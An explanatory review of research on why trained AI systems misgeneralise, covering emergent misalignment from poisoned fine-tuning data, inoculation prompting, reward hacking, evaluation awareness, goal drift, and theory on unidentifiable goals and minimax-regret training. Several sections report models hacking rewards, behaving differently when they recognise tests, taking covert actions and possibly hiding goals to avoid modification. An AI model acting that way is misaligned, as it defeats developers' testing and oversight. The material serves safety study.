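A developer who suspects that some training data is bad might dilute it with good data. The poisonous fish recipes tested this. Dubiński and colleagues took eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, wrote a sea-related version of each, and sampled 100 answers to every version. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. On the sea-related versions, besides the 8.7% on the fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry and 1.4% of the time when the user asked for historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner. The maritime industry has little to do with recipes, so the cue was broader than the subject of the training examples.

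They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. This time they left the eight questions alone and changed the system prompt, which was either empty or told the model to put its answer into a Python template. In another version, they trained the model on the insecure code first and on good chat afterwards. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Model | No system prompt | Coding prompt |
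|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

Making a tenth of the training data good removed nearly all the misalignment that an ordinary test would find. But with the coding prompt, GPT-4o was almost as misaligned when 20% of the data was insecure code as when 90% was, so diluting the data mostly changed the contexts in which the model misbehaved.

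The averages also hide differences between questions. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt sometimes fell as the share of insecure code grew. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check that this wasn't noise.

Good data reduced misalignment much more when it came after the bad data than when the two were mixed. Dubiński and colleagues stress that some misalignment survived: 0.41% of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. That rate matters for a model that answers millions of questions, but it is a small fraction of the rate after mixing.

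One might suspect that mixing causes the problem by teaching the model a contrast between contexts where it should behave badly and contexts where it should behave well. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tested this by training three smaller models only on harmful examples, all of which contained a trigger. Without the trigger, misaligned answers fell to between 0% and 1%. With it, they returned to between 12.2% and 22.8%, and rewording the trigger did not break the link. So models can confine bad behaviour to a context even when the new training data contains no good behaviour to contrast it with. (They had presumably seen plenty of decent behaviour in their original training.)

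### Prompts that present bad behaviour as acceptable

Another approach is to keep the bad examples but give the model an innocent reason for them. In an early case, the users in the examples wanted insecure code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they put the questions into a prompt that mentioned preparing materials for a class and having only legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the prompt also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%.

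Inoculation prompting is a more systematic version of this approach. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it plausible, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to follow that instruction without behaving worse in general.

In one test, GPT-4.1 models were trained on the insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These inoculated models later gave misaligned answers under system prompts as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant", at rates of up to 31%, depending on the prompt. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

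One training set mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. Trained on this set without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the test used the same format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of them when there was no system prompt, but those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time when the researchers restored the instruction.

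Other prompts also brought the persona back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others that differed only in their random seed did so in up to 90% of replies. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so these results don't show that this usually happens.

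Training a model on its own outputs, known as on-policy data, reduced the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. When they used that instruction again in the test, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers. Harmless or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

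The other change was to include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on wrong answers from a model that had not reasoned first, and 3.1% of the time when the training data contained both reasoning and answers. When the researchers had the other model reason and then deleted the reasoning from the data, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on DeepSeek-V3.1 seeing any reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the empty markers left around the deleted text may have had some effect.

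### Misalignment after training on production tasks

These experiments used small datasets that the researchers had designed to produce bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with realistic reinforcement learning. Their models learned to hack rewards, earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how tasks were scored, and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

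A hidden goal could explain this result, because an agent with tools has more opportunity to do harm than a chatbot. But the agentic tests also looked less like the safety training, so the training may not have carried over to them. A chat question in an unfamiliar format would help tell these explanations apart, because it would differ from the safety training without giving the model new opportunities to do harm.

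Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in this setting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues think it worked better here than in their own experiments partly because the training was on-policy and included reasoning, and partly because reward hacking is less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. They also note that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added such a prompt to finished episodes and trained on those, misalignment still appeared, especially in agentic tests.

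### How training can change which policy a model expresses

Safety training might leave a model's bad behaviour intact and only make it appear less often. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, from the 2026 ICLR conference, presents a simple mechanism for this, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the full account. They treat a model as a mixture of policies,

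$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}},$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, and $w_i$ is the share of replies that come from policy $\pi_i$. Each policy may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning can change the shares but not the policies. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks, and the whole mixture earns $\bar{R}$, then training changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

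$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}).$$

A policy becomes more common if it does better than average and less common if it does worse. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy that does worse than the best eventually disappears. The formula for this change doesn't depend on what a policy does outside the training tasks.

They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with the larger share increases its lead. Suppose training uses only tasks of type A, and a model starts with three policies. One answers correctly only on A and has a 60% share, another answers correctly on both A and B and has 20%, and the third answers correctly only on B and has 20%. By the time training has reduced the third policy to 1%, the A-only policy has about 90% and the policy that works on both has about 9%. The more general policy's share falls even though it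 always earns the highest reward, because the model expresses it less often and so training reinforces it less.

To build a model that matched the theory, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond to multiple-choice science questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered correctly when the question carried the tag "Distribution: A" and refused when it carried "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The model learned to use each name about half the time, and it answered 40% of questions correctly under either tag.

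The next stage was reinforcement learning on questions with tag A, which rewarded only correct answers. The model soon answered as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose to 63% under tag A, close to the original Gemma's 65%, and fell to zero under tag B. The questions were the same under both tags, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on tag B instead had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in larger models, when two different sets of questions replaced the tags, and when the policies reasoned in English or Chinese instead of using names.

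Another experiment imitated a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks. Each of three policies answered questions labelled with years up to its own cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 shifted 81% of the replies to the 2025 policy, and then training on questions labelled 2026 shifted 96% to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

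The experiment's setup partly guaranteed that last result, because none of the three policies could answer questions from 2027. Similarly, neither Alice nor Bob answered under both tags, so training had no general policy to select. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training produces such a mixture. The result about ties is more worrying for practice, because training favours a narrower policy that started out more common even though a policy that works everywhere exists.

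### Tests and real use as different contexts

Testing and real use are also different contexts. This matters to developers because safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in real use as it did in the test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Many models can tell tests from real use to some degree. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agentic tasks and asked whether each came from a test. On the scale that Zech and colleagues used for their X-ray network, where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each company did best among that company's models. The scores depend on which records are used. For instance, every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, regardless of which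 company built the model doing the rating.

Smaller open models are worse at telling tests from real use, and some of their apparent skill comes from recognising the format of tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 models did better than chance, with a best score of 0.714. They then used prompts in which a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like a benchmark question. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model that had relied mostly on format fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

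A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. Li and colleagues asked their models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would do so unprompted or act on it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The probe's score for a prompt also barely helped predict whether the model would mention a test.

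Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour changes with context by keeping a request the same and varying how they present it. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0%. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better in tests. But it fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt added that the situation was real. A model that behaved better only when tested should have complied more often in that case. Perhaps both additions made the request sound more serious.

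Presenting a request as hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models, making them refuse less often. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 flatly refused 16.5% of requests when told they were real and 10.7% of the same requests when told they were hypothetical. This is weak evidence about how models respond to being tested, because a hypothetical request might reasonably call for less caution whether or not it is part of a test.

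Nayan and colleagues compared measures of detection, behaviour and control across the open models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. That correlation was strong and negative (−0.79), so models that were better at detecting tests tended to behave less consistently when the presentation changed. The two may be connected, but a correlation across models doesn't show that detection causes the inconsistency. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved detection and might also make models more sensitive to phrasing.

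Experiments that intervene on a model provide better evidence, although they can also mislead. In earlier studies, steering a model's activations to suppress signs of evaluation awareness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, which suggests that it had been refusing because it suspected a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the neurons responsible for these signs of awareness in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They selected the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then fixed each neuron at its average value in the other sentences.

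The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less. The loss of those mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals, which also fell in responses where the model would not have mentioned a test anyway. Many of the units pushed the model towards refusal directly, so the intervention had reduced caution as well as awareness. When Feng and colleagues left that part of the units' output alone, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. Some of the remaining drop could still come from a reduction in unspoken awareness of being tested, because the intervention weakened the signal that a probe for such awareness detects.

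Recognising a test may still affect how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. This is closer to a direct demonstration, because the researchers changed the thoughts themselves. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a developer can't infer it from a detection score.

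### Goal drift in long tasks

In a long task the context changes as the agent works, because its own earlier actions become part of what it reads. Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent's behaviour departs from the goal in its system prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measured this in a stock-trading simulation where the agent's goal was to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents kept to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the records of weaker agents that had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

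An agent with a firm goal should have noticed that the earlier trades didn't serve that goal and changed course, since it was capable of pursuing the goal from a fresh start. Instead, the agent seems to have inferred from the record what kind of agent it was supposed to be. Gemma's internal representations shifted similarly when Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations it had never had. A more charitable explanation is that the agent took the earlier trades as evidence that its employer had accepted a change of plan.

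Drift can also have more than one cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal remains but the agent loses track of which object it concerns. An agent told to sell one company's shares might forget the instruction or sell another company's shares. Neither mistake means the agent has acquired a new goal, though an observer who sees only the trades could easily conclude that it has.

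### Hidden goal, characters or cues

The idea of a single hidden goal fits these results worst. A fishing trip gives a model no better opportunity to misbehave than a road trip, and a model hiding a goal gains nothing by calling itself Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Models mostly misbehaved when the context resembled their training data, rather than when they had a better opportunity. The exception is the agentic tests of MacDiarmid and colleagues, where the contexts that resembled the training data also offered more opportunity.

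This doesn't rule out hidden goals in other systems. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their experiments with deceptive models in mind, which behave well in training to avoid modification and pursue other goals later. Such a model could also succeed under one tag and fail under another. But their own model did this without any planning, so the pattern alone isn't evidence of deception.

Cues explain when a model misbehaves much better than they explain what it then does. Python templates, mentions of the sea and a few words shared with an old instruction all worked as triggers. When Tülu 3 answered formal wording with code after chunky post-training, it was only repeating a pairing from its data. The fish data paired fish with poisonous recipes, but the model trained on it gave misaligned answers about making money and being bored. To cover those answers, a list of learned cues and responses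 would need entries that the training data didn't contain.

The idea of characters provides the missing explanation. Someone who poisons recipes is probably malicious in other ways, and the model's training text includes enough about such people for it to continue the pattern. The Hitler experiment is the clearest case, because the 90 training answers were harmless individually and became sinister only as a description of one man. The idea of characters also explains why an innocent reason for the insecure code prevented broad misalignment on ordinary questions, since a teacher's assistant and a saboteur may write the same code but would answer other questions differently.

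The most plausible account combines the two views, with cues affecting which character appears and that character affecting everything else. The switch is rarely complete. Even with the fishing trip as a cue, fewer than one in ten answers were misaligned, so the cue changed how likely each character was to appear, as it might in a mixture of policies.

It is less clear whether these characters have goals. Dubiński and colleagues calculated their rates from separate answers to separate questions, so the rates measure how often a malicious answer appears, not whether a model that gives one will keep pursuing the same end for the rest of the conversation. The mixture account is compatible with either possibility, because it could be that the model selects a policy once at the start or again with every reply.

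## What training across many environments can guarantee

If a system misbehaves in situations missing from its training, one remedy is to train it in more situations. This often works, as it did when researchers placed the coin at random in a few of CoinRun's training levels. But nobody can train a system in every situation, so developers need to know which failures varied training rules out and under what conditions.

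### Two goals and two mazes

Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor, and its run ends when it reaches either the cheese or the right-hand end. In the first corridor, the cheese is at the right-hand end, two squares away. Running right is the best policy whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to reach the end, so we can't tell from its behaviour which it wants. In the second corridor, the cheese is six squares to the left and the end is still two squares to the right, so the best direction depends on which goal the mouse has.

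If the mouse goes left, the cheese must be worth more to it than the end, but the end may still be worth something. Say the cheese is worth 1, the end is worth $v$, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. At the start, the cheese is 6 steps away, so it is worth $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$, and the end is 2 steps away, so it is worth $0.8^2 v = 0.64v$. Going left is then best only if $v$ is at most 0.41. If the mouse also goes left when the cheese is 12 steps away, $v$ is at most 0.11.

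Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. A theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell states exactly which rewards fit. Let $R$ list the reward for each state of the environment, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor (0.8 for the mouse). The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ holds the same probabilities for an agent that takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

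$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the policy's total discounted reward from each starting state. The inequality therefore requires that no single change of action would lead to better states on average. Each environment adds more such inequalities, so observing the same agent in more environments can shrink the set of rewards that fit but never enlarge it.

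Observing an agent in more environments never narrows the set of rewards that fit its behaviour to a single one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how an agent behaves in any environment, so that ambiguity is harmless. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Further experiments can remove the ambiguity that matters, which is between rewards that fit all the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another one.

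An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few experiments to determine an agent's rewards. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best state is left. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough to determine every reward to within 0.01.

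Real experimenters can't make an action carry a mouse from one corner of a maze to the opposite one, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only build walls. In their 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even with the best combination of a single maze and a rule for choosing among the rewards that fitted behaviour in it, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points. Amin and Singh also prove that always trying the environment that will eliminate the most rewards in the worst case takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

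These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the states the experimenter has listed. The maze agents that responded to brightness in a single colour channel show how the second assumption can fail. An experimenter whose list distinguished only lines from gems could have run every possible test with those objects without finding what the agents were responding to.

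### Goals that training can't tell apart

By the same mathematics, a perfectly trained agent might have any goal that makes its behaviour optimal in every training environment.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this in a definition and a lemma. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of training settings, $U$ the reward used in training and $\tilde{U}$ some other goal. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every setting in $\mathcal{S}$. The goals diverge substantially if, in some setting, every policy optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$.

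The lemma concerns a training method that may return any agent that behaves optimally in the training settings. If the intended goal $U$ and another goal $\tilde{U}$ are ambiguous in training and diverge substantially elsewhere, the method may return a capable agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ in every setting. Its behaviour in the training settings is also optimal for $U$, so correct feedback reveals no errors and the method may return it. In a setting where the goals diverge, the agent competently pursues $\tilde{U}$ and does very badly on $U$.

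This shows what is possible but not how often it happens. The lemma assumes that training doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well, whereas real training methods strongly favour some, such as those that rely on easily extracted cues. The lemma would not apply to a method that reliably favoured the intended goal. In CoinRun, training usually favoured the wrong goal, but researchers learned that by experiment and could not have derived it from the lemma.

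Adding a training setting where two goals conflict removes the ambiguity between them. But if training leaves out any setting, it is still possible to invent a goal that fits the training data, such as "get the coin in the training levels and avoid it in all others". Training that favours simple rules is unlikely to produce such a contrived goal. Still, unless training covers every setting, a guarantee about goals needs assumptions about both the data and what the training method favours.

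### What a robust agent must know

At first, the prospects look better for features. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model records which variables affect which others and how strongly, so it can predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. Correlations alone aren't always enough to predict this. For example, an agent that knew only that grass and cows go together couldn't predict whether removing the grass would remove the cow.

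Their measure of coping is regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as setting everyone's blood pressure to the same value or moving an object two squares to the left. If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its policies alone. The error in each of the model's probabilities is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

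The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent switches decisions. For example, suppose a doctor must treat all the patients in a group or none of them. Treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, and treating a patient from a new ward does an unknown amount of good, $\Delta$. If a share $q$ of the group is healthy and the rest come from the new ward, treatment is worthwhile when $(1-q)\Delta > q$. A doctor who stops treating when $q$ reaches 75% must therefore expect a benefit of 3 units for each patient from the new ward. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition for the rest of the proof. To keep control of the outcome, the agent must know what directly affects that outcome, then what affects those things, and so on back through the whole environment.

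The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must have low regret under local interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe.
- It learns which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, or the agent would have no reason to learn about it.
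- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This fits a system that classifies X-rays but not one that walks through a maze.

Richens and Everitt expected that the last assumption was mostly for convenience. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools.

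A related theorem concerns agents that cope with new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If an action leads from one state to another with probability $P$, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

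$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and 0.03 when $n$ is 501. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

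These theorems all assume an agent that already copes with change, and they don't guarantee that varied training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that data from a single environment usually can't show whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels, so no method can learn to handle every shift from such data without further assumptions.

Two environments may not be enough either. In the coloured digits, colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments, so relying on colour worked until the test. Ordinary training would steer a model away from colour only if it included enough examples where colour did worse than shape. The training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed instead treats the difference in colour's reliability between the two training environments as a warning against relying on it.

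### Why a good model of the world leaves the goal open

With a causal model of CoinRun, an agent could predict where each jump will take it and what happens when it touches the coin. That knowledge is as useful for avoiding the coin as for collecting it. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that a causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any reward that depends on the model's variables.

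Their main theorem also takes the reward as given. It describes what an agent must know if it has low regret on that reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* stresses this limit, and the misguided agent in its lemma can have a perfect model of the world. An agent with low regret on the intended reward in every setting would have to act on the intended goal wherever goals conflict. But this depends on the low regret, which no developer can confirm in settings nobody has tried.

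Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which each can be worked out from the other two. Planning derives the policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy, and their own method recovers the environment from the policy and the goal. These inferences can require a lot of evidence, and a reward can be fully identified only by knowing the best policy in several environments.

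An agent may be unpredictable even to an observer who knows its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system whose goal is to make its patients healthy. It has learned from past patients that treatment A makes 60% of them healthy and treatment B makes 40% healthy. New patients arrive who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of two levels. Two causal models are consistent with everything observed so far. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The system's past choices don't show which model it has learned, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will now choose.

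Observing the system in more environments narrows the range of models it might have, which sometimes rules out a dangerous choice. These observations rule out less if the system may have learned a proxy that is only correlated with patients' health. If the proxy might be unrelated to health, the system's past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

### Training on the worst levels

The difficulty in the maze games was that revealing levels, those in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict, were too rare to matter much to the average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst case instead. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$, its regret there is

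$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

and minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose an agent pursues a proxy goal and so loses a reward of 1 on 1% of levels. Its average loss is only 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average reward may well keep it. If an adversary instead chooses the levels to maximize the agent's loss, it will use only that 1%. The average loss is then 1, far above the 0.02 tolerance, so the agent is ruled out.

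If an agent can see everything relevant about each level, pursuing the intended goal perfectly gives it no regret on any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\epsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of those levels in deployment. If some relevant information is hidden, even the best policy has some regret, and the bound is weaker.

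No existing method finds the minimax-regret policy exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. They compared both with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, varying the share of revealing levels in the underlying distribution from one in 10 to one in 100,000.

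With an exact calculation of regret, ACCEL produced the intended behaviour in all three games at every share of revealing levels above zero. Running ordinary training for much longer helped only slightly in the one game for which the researchers report it, and did not match ACCEL. When there were no revealing levels, the regret methods had none to amplify, and ACCEL could prevent the problem only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

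Regret can be calculated exactly in a small maze because a program can find the best route. Elsewhere, the researchers had to estimate the best possible reward, and their practical estimator used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level. This estimate was badly wrong in the keys-and-chests game, where the revealing levels have many keys and few chests. Suppose an agent could open three chests on such a level but has never opened more than one. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary discards a level the agent needs to train on. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse in that game than ordinary training.

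This is good evidence that using regret can reveal rare levels that an average hides, though the games were small and the researchers designed the proxies themselves.

### What the designers still have to supply

An advantage of minimax-regret training is that designers don't need to know the proxy in advance. If the space of possible levels includes one that reveals the proxy, a good enough adversary will find it. But designers decide which levels that space contains. A generator that moves the cheese around the maze can expose an agent that runs to the corner. A generator that never puts a yellow gem next to a red line can't show which of the two an agent trained on yellow lines would choose.

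A language model could help designers think of such differences. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of a mouse's runs through mazes with the cheese near the upper right corner, and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese in random places, asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two runs was better, and trained a reward model on its answers. They finished training the mouse in the original mazes with rewards from this model.

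This improved its behaviour in the test for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. It made no difference when the region was a single square. The new reward was based on mazes where the cheese and the corner were apart, but in that case the mouse never trained in one. Today's models would probably be better at spotting the problem, but that alone wouldn't have helped this mouse, because someone also has to include such mazes in the training.

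A system that talks to the public faces far more situations than any set of mazes contains. Mixing in good data did not correct the model trained on poisoned fish recipes when it was asked about the maritime industry, and its developers would have had to think of such questions. Regret is also hard to estimate for open-ended conversation, because nobody knows the score of the best possible answer.

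Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is still correct on the revealing levels, and they acknowledge that designers are most likely to get it wrong in rare cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a case where this assumption fails. Suppose an engineer trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and all the engineer's labels are right. The model then earns the same reward whether it says if the code is correct or says what the engineer would say. These answers differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see. Adding such code to the training would make matters worse, because the engineer would label it wrongly. The paper proves that if the model can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, the best policy in training is to repeat them. The engineer in this example knows which difference matters and may even be able to generate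 the code, but can't label it correctly.

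## How far the biological comparisons carry over

An animal's instincts were shaped by the environments its ancestors lived in, and nobody can go back and add environments that were missing. Some animals respond to roads as competently as they would to water, or to discarded bottles as they would to a mate, with disastrous results. Biologists were studying such cases long before researchers tested trained agents by moving the coin in CoinRun. Their theories help explain trained systems only where the same mechanism operates in both, and the remaining animal cases serve only as illustrations.

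### Gull chicks and a painted rod

Newly hatched gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which makes the parent bring up food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Perdeck showed herring gull chicks a series of model heads. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip, though it hardly resembled a gull. Biologists call the rod a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one.

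In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) repeated the test with 31 incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds they pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a realistic card model of an adult's head. Two findings count against Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where it looks narrow and the red spot looks long. A model of the head from below got only 16.2 pecks, and chicks of species with no red spot also show supernormal pecking. Ross-Smith found some evidence that the rod resembles food, since worms can be thin, reddish and ringed, but she couldn't rule out that the preference is an accident of the chicks' nervous system.

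People often cite Tinbergen's work as showing that chicks prefer a red patch on the bill, but in his original data they pecked more at a black one. He had shown the red model more often than the others, and later adjusted his figures to allow for this. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran the experiment both ways. The chicks pecked most at red only when all the models appeared equally often, because they lost interest in red when it appeared more often than the rest. Tinbergen had guessed correctly, but the apparent preference depended on the procedure, as it did for the maze-running agents when shrunken images hid the yellow line.

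This research carries over best where it concerns learning. After an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one doesn't, it may respond most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one does, but more. Psychologists call this peak shift, and Ross-Smith notes that some researchers consider it essentially the same as a supernormal response.

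A simple classifier does something similar. Say it learns to recognise parents by the redness $x$ of their bills, from examples in which parents have a redness of 0.6 and other birds 0.4. It might learn the rule

$$P(\text{parent}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-22(x - 0.5)}},$$

which gives 90% at 0.6 and 10% at 0.4. For a redness of 0.9, which no parent has, it gives 99.98%. Training only required the rule to separate the two kinds of bill, and a score that keeps rising does that well.

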